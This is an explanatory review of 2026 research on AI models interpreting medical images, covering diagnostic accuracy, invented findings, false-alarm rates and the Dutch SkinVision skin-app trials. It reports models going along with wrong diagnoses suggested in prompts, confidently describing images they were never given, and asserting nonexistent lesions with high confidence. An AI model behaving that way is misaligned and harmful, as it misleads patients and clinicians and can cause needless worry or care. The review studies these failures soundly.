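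In November 2026, the same group released a successor, Neuro-VL, trained on nearly a million examinations. In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested it on 31,975 questions about where an abnormality was, what it looked like and what it was. Averaged across question types and groups of scans, Neuro-VL was 15.9 percentage points more accurate than OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The gap was especially wide for children's scans, where Neuro-VL got 89.2% right and GPT-5.4 got 61.8%.

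Neuro-VL also beat NeuroVFM by 23 points, so GPT-5.4 outscored NeuroVFM by about seven. The format may have put NeuroVFM at a disadvantage, since its developers had paired it with a language model to write findings rather than answer set questions. Still, this specialised model clearly beat GPT-5 at one task but lost to a later general-purpose model at another, so training on hospital data does not guarantee a lasting advantage.

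The developers ran all these comparisons themselves, and some of the test scans came from their own hospital. But the Neuro-VL tests also included 24 public datasets from 21 countries, so familiarity with Michigan's scanners probably doesn't explain the whole result.

Zhao and colleagues also tested how easily a prompt could mislead the models. They used 246 brain MRI examinations that showed either a glioma (a type of brain tumour) or tissue that had died after losing its blood supply. GPT-5.4's interpretation matched the true diagnosis in 99.6% of cases when the prompt supplied that diagnosis, but in only 44.5% when the prompt supplied a wrong one. Neuro-VL's figure fell only from 95.1% to 90.2%. A person who asks a chatbot whether a scan shows the tumour they are worried about may be suggesting a diagnosis in the same way.

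General-purpose models also did badly in a company's simulation of British radiology exams. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes 70 rapid-reading exam sheets and a separate set of longer cases, and no general-purpose model passed any sheet of either kind. The company was promoting its own radiology model, and it deliberately set high pass marks that its own radiologists would have set much lower. A pass-or-fail result also doesn't show how close a model came to passing, so this is weaker evidence than RadLE that the models are far behind.

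### High scores with no image

A high score on an image test does not always mean that a model can interpret images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) gave models 200 questions about images without supplying any images. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. The rate was 90–100% for most models when they were given the extra instructions that researchers often add in tests.

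Asadi and colleagues call these descriptions mirages. When they then removed the images from six widely used tests, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average.

The effect of removing the images varied between models. On MedXpertQA-MM, a test of 2,000 difficult medical questions with five answer choices each, GPT-5.1 got 65.5% right with the images and about 44% without them. Gemini 3 Pro got 77.8% with them and about 38% without. Random guessing would get 20%. Both models gained a lot from the images, but much of their score did not depend on them.

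A model can do this because the text contains clues. A question may include the patient's age and symptoms, or only one of its answer choices may be a common disease. The people or software writing the questions may also leave patterns that humans do not notice. Some questions may have been in the model's training data.

To see how much such clues could help a model, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice test about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On new questions, it beat every leading AI model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote convincing explanations of X-rays it had never been given. An AI model that beats radiologists on such a test may therefore be exploiting clues in the questions.

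The researchers also removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. On the remaining quarter of MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 41.1% and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 77.8% to 52.3%.

These lower scores probably understate the models' ability. The filter removes questions that a model answered by luck and questions that it could also have answered from the image. It may also leave behind questions whose wording points to the wrong answer. On a microscopy test with five choices, GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% after filtering, worse than random guessing. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the filtered scores only to compare models, and they do not claim that models never use the images.

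RadLE is much less vulnerable to this problem. Its first version used the same prompt for every case, with no symptoms or answer choices, so the text offered almost no clues. *Item-Level Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models in Neuroradiology* (2026) used 106 multiple-choice questions with images from Radiopaedia, a public website. The answer choices could therefore provide clues, and the models may have seen the images in training. GPT-5 scored about 68% on these questions, compared with 91.5% for expert neuroradiologists. It scored 40% on the Israeli examinations and 30% on RadLE. The cases differed in difficulty, but the answer choices probably explain some of the gap too.

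Mirages can also cause false alarms directly. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" and refusals to diagnose were among the most common responses, but overall the model named a disease more often. These diseases included melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a user's photograph of a mole failed to upload and the app did not show an error, the user could still receive a cancer warning.

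### Why these scores do not measure false alarms

The RadLE score measures whether a model names the correct diagnosis, so it is neither sensitivity nor specificity. A model can detect that something is wrong and still name the wrong disease. In one case, GPT-5 identified that a collarbone was out of place but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder instead of an injury to the joint above it. The patient would still have learned correctly that they were injured. A model's accuracy on RadLE may therefore be much lower than its sensitivity to disease in general.

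Specificity is a bigger problem because calculating it requires people without the condition. The first version of RadLE included only cases with a definite and difficult diagnosis, and it asked for a diagnosis on every image. A model that reported disease in every image would lose no points for doing so.

Suppose two models score 50% on RadLE and both flag 90% of people who are ill, but one correctly clears 95% of healthy people and the other clears none. Among 1,000 people, ten of whom are ill, each model correctly flags nine. The first also raises about 50 false alarms, so roughly 15% of its alarms are correct. The second raises 990 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. For a healthy person who uploads a scan, this difference matters far more than whether the model can recognise a ureterocele.

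A higher score on difficult cases also does not imply fewer false alarms, since a model could learn to name rare diseases without getting better at recognising a normal scan. Estimating the false-alarm rate requires normal images. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 320 normal brain examinations and found that it wrongly reported significant disease in about one in eight.

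## How often do AI models report disease on normal images?

Nine of the latest general-purpose models reported a lesion 9% to 31% of the time when researchers asked them about images with no known lesion. Earlier models varied much more, from about 5% to 96%. The rate depends on the model, the question and the hospital that took the image. At any of these rates, most alarms in apparently healthy people would be false.

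### Invented findings on chest X-rays

Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, tested six models on 856 chest X-rays from one American hospital. They counted 153 as normal because the radiologist's report did not confirm any of 12 common abnormalities. They asked each model to describe all the findings in each image, answer yes or no about one specific finding, and give a differential diagnosis (a list of diseases that could explain the image), for a total of 15,408 answers. Software searched the answers for the 12 abnormalities, ignored any that the model had ruled out, and compared the rest with the radiologist's report.

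| Model | Normal X-rays, all questions | All X-rays, description | All X-rays, yes or no | All X-rays, differential diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 7.6% | 79.1% | 27.6% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2-VL | 43.4% | 83.2% | 65.0% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.0% | 86.9% | 29.8% | 96.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 69.3% | 81.7% | 20.9% | 98.8% |
| InternVL2 | 70.8% | 97.2% | 33.9% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 95.7% | 20.8% | 97.2% |

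The table gives the share of answers with at least one error. On a normal X-ray the error is an invented finding, while on the other X-rays it may also be a missed finding. BiomedCLIP did best on normal images, but it only matches an image to a fixed list of labels and does not write a report. Across all six models, the most common invented findings were hazy patches in the lung, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart.

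Yes/no questions drew far fewer errors than open ones, and Wang and Li recommend them as the easiest first defence. For Gemini 3 Flash, however, the improvement mostly reflects how often the right answer was yes. Yes was correct for 79% of these questions, so a model that always said yes would have been wrong only 21% of the time, almost exactly Gemini's error rate. Gemini's sensitivity and specificity averaged 52.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Together, these figures imply that Gemini said yes to about 93% of the questions about absent findings.

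GPT-5.1 did so for only about 19%. By the same calculation, roughly 70% of its longer answers about normal X-rays contained an invented finding. A narrow question therefore seems to have prevented many of GPT-5.1's false alarms but few of Gemini's.

Some of these errors may not be real. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, which may omit trivial abnormalities, so a model that correctly mentioned one would be marked wrong. Wang and Li acknowledge that asking for a differential diagnosis of a normal X-ray also invites speculation, and their software may have counted diseases that a model listed only as possibilities. But the software would have missed any invented findings outside the 12 categories. Two researchers checked 250 answers by hand and mostly agreed with the software, but they were trained in clinical informatics, not radiology.

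Wang and Li also report that the largest share of clinically dangerous errors occurred on normal X-rays. This result is weaker because it relies mainly on another AI model, Gemini, to judge the answers. Gemini flagged 34 of 38 answers that the human checkers considered free of errors.

A model's stated confidence is little help in spotting a false alarm. Qwen2-VL reported 100% confidence in 89% of its answers, and about three-quarters of those contained an error. *Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, 2026) tested six models on about 4,000 brain MRI slices and similarly found that between 33% and 46% of their answers were wrong but highly confident. These included errors of every kind, not just false alarms.

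### Does it help to ask several models?

Wang and Li combined the answers of their six models and counted a finding only if enough of them reported it.

| Models that had to agree | Absent findings reported | Real findings missed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 32.9% | 12.4% |
| At least two | 14.9% | 30.0% |
| At least three | 5.4% | 53.0% |
| At least four | 0.8% | 72.7% |

Requiring three models to agree removed five-sixths of the invented findings but missed more than half of the real ones. Giving more weight to the better-calibrated models was a better compromise, reporting 9.9% of absent findings and missing 35.8% of real ones.

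The percentages in the middle column apply to each possible finding, and a model could falsely report any of 12 findings on a normal X-ray. If the 5.4% rate holds for normal images, the three-model rule would still produce about 0.65 false findings per X-ray.

A patient could try something similar by showing an X-ray to several chatbots, but agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears because models often make the same mistakes. In this test, Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT tended to get the same questions wrong (correlation 0.82), though errors overlapped much less in other pairs.

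### How often would a bone alarm be right?

*Performance of multimodal large language models for the detection and characterization* (2026) describes a test with better labels, which came from laboratory diagnoses or agreement among expert radiologists. Researchers in İzmir, Turkey, used 3,646 bone X-rays, 1,817 with a tumour and 1,829 without. They gave five models one X-ray at a time, with the patient's age and sex, and asked whether it showed any bone lesion and, if so, whether the lesion was benign or malignant.

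The first two columns below show the measured results. The other columns apply those results to 1,000 people, five of whom have a lesion. This 0.5% prevalence is only an illustration, since nobody knows how common bone lesions are among people who show their X-rays to a chatbot.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alarms | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 68.9% | 91.6% | 3.4 | 84 | 4.0% |
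| MedGemma 4B | 82.3% | 53.3% | 4.1 | 465 | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 62.0% | 53.3% | 3.1 | 465 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2% | 20.1% | 4.9 | 795 | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 3.8% | 5.0 | 957 | 0.5% |

In the test itself, where half the X-rays showed a tumour, about 89% of GPT-5.2's alarms were correct, compared with 4% in this example.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed almost no tumours, but only because it reported a lesion on nearly every X-ray. An alarm from it would barely raise a person's chance of having a lesion, from 0.5% to about 0.515%.

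The published figures also imply that Claude called about half of the tumour-free X-rays malignant. GPT-5.2 wrongly called only about 30 of the 3,646 X-rays malignant, but it labelled just 66 of the 228 malignant tumours as malignant, compared with 194 for Claude.

The set-up may have affected these results. The researchers told the models to answer without explanation and set a short output limit, which left little room to reason. Radiologists did not read the same single images, so the study does not show how many false alarms they would have raised.

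### Models that miss disease instead

Other tests found the opposite problem, with models missing disease that was present. *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* (2026) reports a test of GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on 10,675 chest X-rays, 2,379 of which showed a pneumothorax (air that has leaked into the space around a lung). Researchers asked the models to answer 1 if a pneumothorax was present or strongly suspected and 0 if it was absent. All three correctly answered 0 for more than 90% of the X-rays without a pneumothorax, but they detected only 16% to 36% of the cases, depending on the model and the size of the pneumothorax.

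AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* describes a similar result from Kobe University in Japan, where researchers tested six models, mostly small or specialised ones, on 154 X-rays with a lung nodule and 93 without. Two models never reported a nodule that wasn't there, but they found only 5% and 11% of the real ones. The most sensitive model found 27% but also reported a nodule on 29% of the X-rays without one.

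Each of these studies counted false alarms for only one disease, so they do not show that the models seldom raise false alarms overall. The Kobe researchers would have counted a report as correct if it wrongly described fluid around the lungs but did not mention a nodule. Someone who asks a chatbot to look for anything wrong could get a false alarm about either.

Alarms can also be unreliable when a model has high specificity for a disease. Gemini 2 Pro had a specificity of 95% for pneumothorax, but its overall accuracy of 79% implies that it found slightly less than a quarter of the cases. At 0.5% prevalence, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. That is lower than GPT-5.2's 4% for bone lesions, despite Gemini's higher specificity, because Gemini missed so many cases.

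### Caution and skill are different things

A reader who reports every doubtful shadow will miss less disease but raise more false alarms than one who reports only obvious disease. The two may be equally good at telling sick people from healthy ones and differ only in how much evidence they need before reporting something.

The sum of sensitivity and specificity is a rough measure of skill. A perfect reader scores 200%, while one who always says yes or tosses a coin scores 100%. On the bone X-rays, GPT-5.2 scored 161%, Gemini 3 Flash 117% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 103%, so GPT-5.2 was better at recognising lesions, not just less likely to report them. In the nodule study, GPT-4o-mini scored 100% because it reported a nodule on 6.5% of the X-rays that had one and 6.5% of those that did not.

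A model's settings can affect how readily it answers yes. PSF-Med (2026), a leaderboard that tests AI models with yes/no questions about chest X-rays, includes results for Claude Opus 5 with reasoning mode on and off. Its published rates imply that, on X-rays from a Spanish hospital, reasoning raised the model's sensitivity from 34% to 50% and its false-positive rate from 2% to 13%.

The source of the X-rays can matter even more. PSF-Med also includes questions about X-rays from a hospital in Boston. Among questions whose answer was no, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly answered yes to about 52% of those about the Boston X-rays, compared with fewer than 1% of those about the Spanish X-rays. Neither figure is typical of everyday use, because the leaderboard uses the 500 hardest questions from each collection.

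Specialised models show the same pattern. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) compared two of them, CheXagent and MedGemma, on two American collections of X-rays, one of them from Boston, and one Spanish collection. CheXagent's false-positive rate for partial lung collapse was 56 percentage points higher on the Boston X-rays than on the other American ones. MedGemma reported no abnormalities in 21,862 judgements about the Spanish X-rays.

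This is another reason to be cautious about the HalluCXR results, because Wang and Li used the same Boston collection. The collection's patients, equipment or labels may make false positives look unusually common. A person who uploads an X-ray from another hospital might be much less likely to get a false alarm from the same model, or more likely to have a disease missed.

### The newest models

*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in October 2026. The test included 288 images without a known lesion. The researchers asked the models either about a specific finding, such as a polyp, or whether the image was abnormal. They published results by type of image for three of the models.

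| Images without a known lesion | Number | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 42 | 0% | 14% | 10% |
| Mixed CT and MRI | 90 | 12% | 13% | 22% |
| Chest X-ray | 50 | 6% | 20% | 26% |
| Breast ultrasound | 15 | 13% | 40% | 60% |
| Colonoscopy | 91 | 11% | 37% | 37% |
| All | 288 | 9.0% | 23.6% | 27.8% |

The other six models reported a finding on 16.7% to 30.9% of these images. All nine were right on 83% to 89% of the images that did show a lesion, so they differed much more in false alarms than in missed disease.

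Gemini 4 Argon, the best model, raised fewer false alarms than Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro without missing more disease. The older model reported a finding on 26.7% of the lesion-free images, about three times as many as Gemini 4 Argon, and was also slightly worse at recognising lesions.

If 0.5% of people had a lesion, about 5% of Gemini 4 Argon's alarms would be correct, compared with 1.6% of GPT-6 Astra's. If 10% did, the figures would be 52% and 26%.

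Doctors also raise false alarms on single images. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist reported a finding on five of 36 lesion-free images from their own specialties (14%). Two trainee doctors reported one in 23 of 64 readings (36%). The samples are small, but they suggest the best model's rate is not unusually high for a reader given only one image and one question.

Some of the models' alarms may also have been correct. At least seven of the nine models reported a finding on 26 of the 288 images, so a few of these images may show real abnormalities missing from the dataset's labels. Gemini 4 Argon raised only 26 alarms in total, so if many were on those same images, its true false-positive rate could be much lower than 9%.

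But the models worked under unusually favourable conditions. Their instructions barred them from reporting a finding they could not see, and allowed them to enlarge the image or decline to decide. A typical chatbot user gives no such instructions.

The CT and MRI tests also used single images. If a model wrongly flags 12% of normal slices and its errors are independent, a person who uploads five normal slices has a 47% chance of at least one false alarm. The real figure is probably lower because neighbouring slices look alike, and processing them together may correct some errors.

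### What the models see when the lesion is gone

Gurram and colleagues also used software to erase the lesion from 219 images and fill the gap with plausible tissue. The nine models still reported the finding on 41% to 62% of the erased images. They may have been responding to other features that often accompany a lesion, or to traces left by the software.

The specialists thought they could still see the finding on 16 of the 36 erased images. On the other 20, which they accepted as free of it, the models still reported it 43% of the time. These results suggest that the models sometimes report a lesion without visual evidence of one, but they are not false-alarm rates for ordinary patients, who do not upload edited scans.

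When the researchers replaced the scan with a plain grey image, all nine models responded with a request for a better picture, and none reported a finding. These models may be better at detecting a missing image than those in the Stanford tests, but their instructions explicitly gave them the option of requesting another image.

### Ordinary photographs

The newest models also report disease in harmless photographs. In *Trick-or-Treat*, Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used AI to create 40 photographs, mostly of normal or benign things that looked a little like signs of disease. One showed ordinary pimples, which resemble chickenpox, and another showed purple nail polish, which resembles the blue nails of someone short of oxygen. Doctors reviewed the photographs before the test.

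In 25% of the photographs, Claude Fable 5.1 described a significant abnormality that was not there. The rate was 35% for Gemini 4 Argon and 37.5% for GPT-6 Astra. With only 40 photographs, these figures are imprecise, and GPT-6 Astra's true rate could be anywhere from 23% to 54%. The researchers also relied on another AI model to mark the answers. They deliberately chose confusing subjects, so the rate for a random photograph of healthy skin is probably lower. But people are most likely to photograph a spot that looks suspicious to them, so confusing pictures may be fairly common in practice.

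### How wording and context change the answer

The models raised more false alarms on the same photographs when Banerjee and colleagues added a chest X-ray that suggested an unrelated disease. The rate rose to 45% for Claude and Gemini and 57.5% for GPT-6 Astra, although Gemini's increase could be due to chance. The models tended to report nonexistent findings that would link the two images. For example, GPT-6 Astra reported that pale-yellow nail polish made the nails hard to assess when it was given only the photograph. With an X-ray showing fluid around the lungs, it reported thickened, discoloured nails, which are a sign of a rare disease that also causes such fluid.

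Adding the X-ray made the models less likely to miss the sign in the photograph when both images pointed to the same disease.

von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, studied written context at RWTH Aachen University Hospital in Germany. They gave seven models 180 images, divided equally between X-ray, CT and MRI. First they asked only for the most likely diagnosis. Then they asked again with the patient's age, sex and main complaint. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 10.6% to 24.0%. The share of answers with a fabricated finding or a misidentified image fell from 81% to 67%, according to the paper's counts.

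The models' explanations often gave the symptoms as the reason for the diagnosis and did not mention anything specific in the image, so the models did not necessarily analyze the images more thoroughly. The extra information also made some correct answers wrong. A patient who describes their symptoms accurately will probably still get a better answer.

Asking for "the most likely diagnosis" may encourage false alarms, because it suggests that there is something to diagnose. In one case, GPT-4o reported a compression fracture on a normal CT scan of the spine. The models in this study are from early 2025, so the error rates are out of date, but the newer tests show that context still affects models' answers.

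General questions seem to produce more false alarms than specific ones. After Gurram and colleagues erased polyps from colonoscopy images, the nine models still reported an abnormality 52% of the time when asked a general question, and a polyp 27% of the time when asked about polyps. The two types of question were asked about different images, and models answering the general question could have correctly reported some other abnormality. Even so, the difference is consistent with the HalluCXR results for GPT-5.1.

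Rephrasing a question without changing its meaning can reverse a model's answer. PSF-Med measures how often this makes a model switch between yes and no. Kimi K3 switched in 5.7% of comparisons, Claude Opus 5 in 8% to 10% depending on its reasoning setting, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 9.7%. These rates come from the hardest questions, so most answers to easier ones are probably more stable. A low rate doesn't mean the answers are correct, because a model that reported disease on every X-ray would never switch.

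Explicit warnings do not stop AI models from reporting lesions that are not in the image. Gurram and colleagues told three of the newest models that a question might name an absent finding, and that reporting one they could not see would be a serious error. They also tried worked examples, higher image resolution and the highest reasoning setting. Each model still reported at least 37% of the erased lesions under every condition.

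## Do consumer AI readings lead to more medical care?

Consumer AI readings led to more medical care in the one case that researchers have measured well. In a Dutch randomized trial, people with free access to an app that assesses photographs of moles were about 50% more likely than others to have an insurance claim for a harmless spot within a year. The number of cancers found did not clearly rise. No published study seems to have tracked which tests people had after uploading a scan to a chatbot. Conclusions about what happens after a scan are therefore inferences from the skin app trial and from experiments in which volunteers asked AI about hypothetical illnesses.

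The app, SkinVision, uses a neural network to immediately rate a user's photograph of a spot as showing a low or high risk of skin cancer. When the researchers first studied it, dermatologists also looked at every photograph and sent the user a correction within 48 hours if they disagreed. In *Studie van UZ Gent benadrukt kansen van digitale huidbeoordeling*, a response to a study by Ghent University Hospital, the company stresses that the app indicates risk and does not make a diagnosis. The company reports more than 600,000 skin checks in the Netherlands in 2025.

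### What the insurance claims showed

In 2019 the Dutch health insurer CZ offered 2.2 million adults free use of the app. About 1% successfully checked at least one spot with it. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023) compared the insurance claims of 18,960 of these users with those of 56,880 non-users, three for each user, matched by age, sex, socioeconomic status, area, other illnesses and any history of skin cancer.

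| Claim to a dermatologist in 2019 | App users | Matched non-users | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premalignant or malignant lesion | 6.0% | 4.6% | 1.3 (1.2–1.4) |
| Mole or benign tumour | 5.9% | 1.7% | 3.7 (3.4–4.1) |
| Unrelated skin problem | 5.3% | 4.9% | 1.1 (1.0–1.2) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. When claims are this uncommon, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two percentages.

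For every 1,000 users, about 14 more people than expected had a claim for a premalignant or malignant lesion, and about 42 more had one for a benign lesion. GPs performed 75 biopsies or excisions per 1,000 users and 34 per 1,000 non-users, but the records do not show what they removed. In hospital, dermatologists removed 20 benign lesions per 1,000 users and 5 per 1,000 non-users. They also removed 35 premalignant or malignant lesions per 1,000 users and 20 per 1,000 non-users, so about half of the extra hospital operations were for benign lesions.

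Dermatological care cost €65 per user and €43 per non-user. Smak Gregoor and colleagues estimate that, including the app itself, each additional premalignant or malignant lesion detected cost €2,567, and they attribute €1,843 of that to benign lesions. Even an app that made no mistakes would have cost an estimated €1,119 per extra lesion, partly because the lesions it found would need treatment. The detected lesions include actinic keratoses, patches of sun-damaged skin that the researchers consider less important to catch early than cancer.

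Most alarms did not lead to a diagnosis of anything dangerous. The app or its dermatologists rated at least one photograph as high risk for 7,041 users, or 37%. Within the year, 9.1% of these people had a claim for a premalignant or malignant lesion and 9.9% had one for a benign lesion, so at least four in five had neither. Some of those with neither probably ignored the alarm. Others may have shown the spot to a GP who dismissed it, but the insurer's data would not show this because it did not separately record ordinary GP visits.

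Repeated use also raised the chance of an alarm. The neural network rated 23.5% of photographs as high risk, but users averaged more than three checks each, which helps explain why 37% of them got at least one high-risk rating.

### Were the users already worried?

The comparison has a serious weakness, because people chose whether to use the app. Suppose two women match on everything in the insurer's records, but one has noticed a mole changing shape. She has more reason to install the app, and she would also have been more likely to see a doctor without it. Matching cannot correct for this because insurers do not record who is worried about a mole.

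The results contain a clear sign of such worry. Among the 11,919 users who received only low-risk ratings, 3.5% had a claim for a mole or benign tumour, about twice the share among their matched non-users, even though the app had raised no alarm. They account for roughly 220 of the 800 or so additional users with a benign claim, calculated from the published counts. Worry probably explains some of the other 580 too, since people who received a high-risk rating were presumably also worried enough to take a photograph.

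The app could still have contributed to more medical care without raising an alarm. Photographing one mole may lead someone to check the others more closely, and some people may not trust a reassuring result from a phone.

Selection of this kind can be extreme. *Artificial Intelligence in Ocular Surface Oncology* describes a non-randomized Chinese trial of an app that screens for tumours on the surface of the eye. Publicity reached 256,053 people, of whom 614 completed a check at home. Doctors confirmed 20 cancers, 19 of them new diagnoses. This rate of about one cancer for every 31 people screened is far higher than expected in the general public, so many of the 614 had probably already noticed something wrong. The app may have helped by prompting them to see a specialist, but the results cannot show how many would have gone anyway.

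### The randomized trial

Randomization deals with this problem because chance decides who gets the app, so worried people end up in both groups. Researchers at Erasmus MC, a hospital in Rotterdam, ran a randomized trial called SPOT with customers of another Dutch insurer, DSW. They published the results in a November 2025 preprint, *The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT*, which does not seem to have appeared in a journal. DSW and SkinVision funded the trial, but the researchers initiated and designed it.

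About 226,000 adults received an invitation in 2021, and 19,009 joined. The researchers randomly gave three in five participants free access to SkinVision for a year. The rest received usual care and advice to see their GP about any spot that worried them.

Claims for benign lesions went up among people with the app. In the trial's entry in the Dutch register Onderzoek met Mensen, the researchers had predicted more skin cancer diagnoses but fewer benign claims in this group. A drop in benign claims would make sense if low-risk ratings reassured people who would otherwise have gone to the doctor.

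| Result after 12 months | Free access to the app (11,473 people) | Usual care (7,536 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any skin cancer | 2.7% | 2.3% | 0.4 points (−0.07 to 0.85) |
| Melanoma | 0.26% | 0.31% | −0.05 points (not significant) |
| Claim for a benign lesion | 3.9% | 2.6% | 1.3 points (0.7 to 1.7) |
| Average cost per person | €63 | €47 | €16 |

MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* reports the melanoma figures from a 2026 congress presentation by the lead researcher, Marlies Wakkee. People with access to the app also had more surgical procedures.

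For every 1,000 people with access, about 12 more had a claim for a benign lesion. About four more had a diagnosis of skin cancer, but the plausible range runs from slightly fewer cancers to eight or nine more. Each additional cancer diagnosis cost about €4,000 if the increase is real, but the extra spending may have produced none. The slides for an earlier talk, *Kunnen we AI inzetten voor het beoordelen van verdachte huidafwijkingen* (Wakkee, 2025), give slightly different cancer counts and a smaller gap between the groups, which was also not significant.

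All these are *intention-to-treat* results, which means they count everyone who received access, whether or not they ever opened the app. (MDedge refers to them as app users.) This keeps the comparison fair but dilutes the effect of using the app. If receiving access changed nothing for people who ignored it, then

effect on users = effect of access ÷ share of people who used the app.

If half of the group used the app, for example, the 1.2-point increase calculated from the raw counts would be about 2.5 points among users. The claims study found a 4.2-point gap between users and non-users. The trial would imply an effect that large only if fewer than a third of those with access had used the app. That seems low for people who had just volunteered for a study of it, so worry probably inflated the claims study's result.

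However, the trial may also understate the effect. Wakkee told the congress that the team was surprised not to find more cancers in the app group, and suggested that joining the trial had prompted people in the control group to have their skin checked. The control group knew what the study was about, and the researchers had told them to see a GP if they were concerned. Extra checks in the control group would narrow the difference between the groups for benign lesions as well as for cancers.

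The volunteers were also unusual in that claims for premalignant or malignant lesions were nearly three times as common among them as among the 207,090 people who did not respond to the invitation. Randomization makes the two groups comparable with each other but not typical of the public. This is less of a problem for consumer AI readings, because someone who photographs a mole or uploads a scan usually has a reason to be concerned.

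The researchers planned to give the control group the app for the second year and then follow everyone for two more years. Longer follow-up should show whether people lose interest in the app and how many melanomas it missed. It will be less useful for measuring overdiagnosis, because the control group will also have had access to the app.

### Can an all-clear save a visit?

Reassurance may still keep some patients from seeing their GP, even though the trial's prediction failed. Wakkee's slides also describe the Rotterdam team's pilot study of 50 patients who already wanted to see their GP about a spot. In the 45 cases with a complete assessment, the app rated 28 of the 35 benign lesions as low risk, and 15 of those 28 patients said they would have stayed at home with that result. The app also rated two of the ten premalignant or malignant lesions as low risk.

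These patients had already decided to see a doctor, so the app could only keep them away. Among the general public, it can also bring in people who would never have gone, and in the trial they apparently outnumbered those it kept away. The pilot also recorded intentions rather than behavior, which Wakkee told MDedge her team is now studying. About half of the pilot's patients could not use the app without help.

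The pilot also gives rare evidence of how an AI reading affects a doctor. Each GP assessed the spot before seeing the app's result, then reconsidered after seeing it. None changed the diagnosis, but in five cases the GP changed the plan. One GP had diagnosed a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, and intended to leave it alone or perhaps freeze it. After seeing a high-risk rating, the GP still believed it was harmless but planned to cut it out, which is a small cascade caused by the app. In another case, a GP who had meant to refer a patient with a mole to a dermatologist saw a low-risk rating and planned a check-up instead. Only three GPs took part, so the study cannot show which kind of change is more common.

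### From a mole to an MRI

SkinVision differs from a chatbot reading an MRI in ways that could lead to either more or less medical care. There is little reason to assume that the regulated app raises fewer false alarms per image. Smak Gregoor and colleagues cite a specificity of 70–78%, so its neural network wrongly flags 22–30% of harmless spots. The newest general-purpose models had false-alarm rates of 9–31% on single images without a known lesion, though the images were not comparable. SkinVision's response to the Ghent study gives the app's sensitivity there as 83% but does not give its specificity.

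However, the SkinVision app assesses one spot at a time for one group of diseases, whereas an open question about an abdominal MRI covers many organs. SkinVision's dermatologists also downgraded a third of the photographs that the neural network had rated as high risk, a check that chatbot users don't get. Both differences suggest that chatbot readings of MRIs would produce more alarms for people to act on.

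When a doctor takes an alarm seriously, a scan is also likely to lead to more care than a mole. A GP can examine a mole, and if it looks doubtful, a minor operation and a laboratory test are usually enough to diagnose it. Few GPs can interpret an MRI, so most would have to ask a radiologist to look again, order another scan or refer the patient to a specialist. Most of the UK Biobank volunteers with a potentially serious finding, for example, had a further scan.

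On the other hand, most people who upload an MRI already have a radiologist's report. If a chatbot suggests a tumour that the report does not mention, the patient may believe the report, and the doctor has a good reason not to order more tests. People who check a mole with SkinVision have no earlier report to compare with the result. Dutch users also got the app through their health insurer, which may have made its advice seem more official than a chatbot's. The app tells people with a high-risk spot to see a doctor, while a chatbot can discuss the finding and may explain that it is common and harmless.

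An alarm from a chatbot is probably less likely to lead to any medical care than a high-risk rating from SkinVision, but the care it does lead to probably costs more. This is a judgement, since nobody has measured either the likelihood or the cost. The trial is good evidence that a consumer AI reading can increase care for harmless conditions, even when the users' insurer supports it and dermatologists supervise it. The trial's 50% figure does not apply to scans.

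### What people do with a chatbot's advice

Whether a false alarm leads to care also depends on whether people believe it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), tested how well people use chatbots when deciding whether to seek help. It covered symptoms and involved no images.

The researchers gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios, such as one about a student who develops a terrible headache at the cinema, and asked them to imagine being the patient. Participants chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever sources they normally would, most often a web search or their own knowledge. Three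 doctors had agreed on the right response to each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response and significantly worse at naming a condition.

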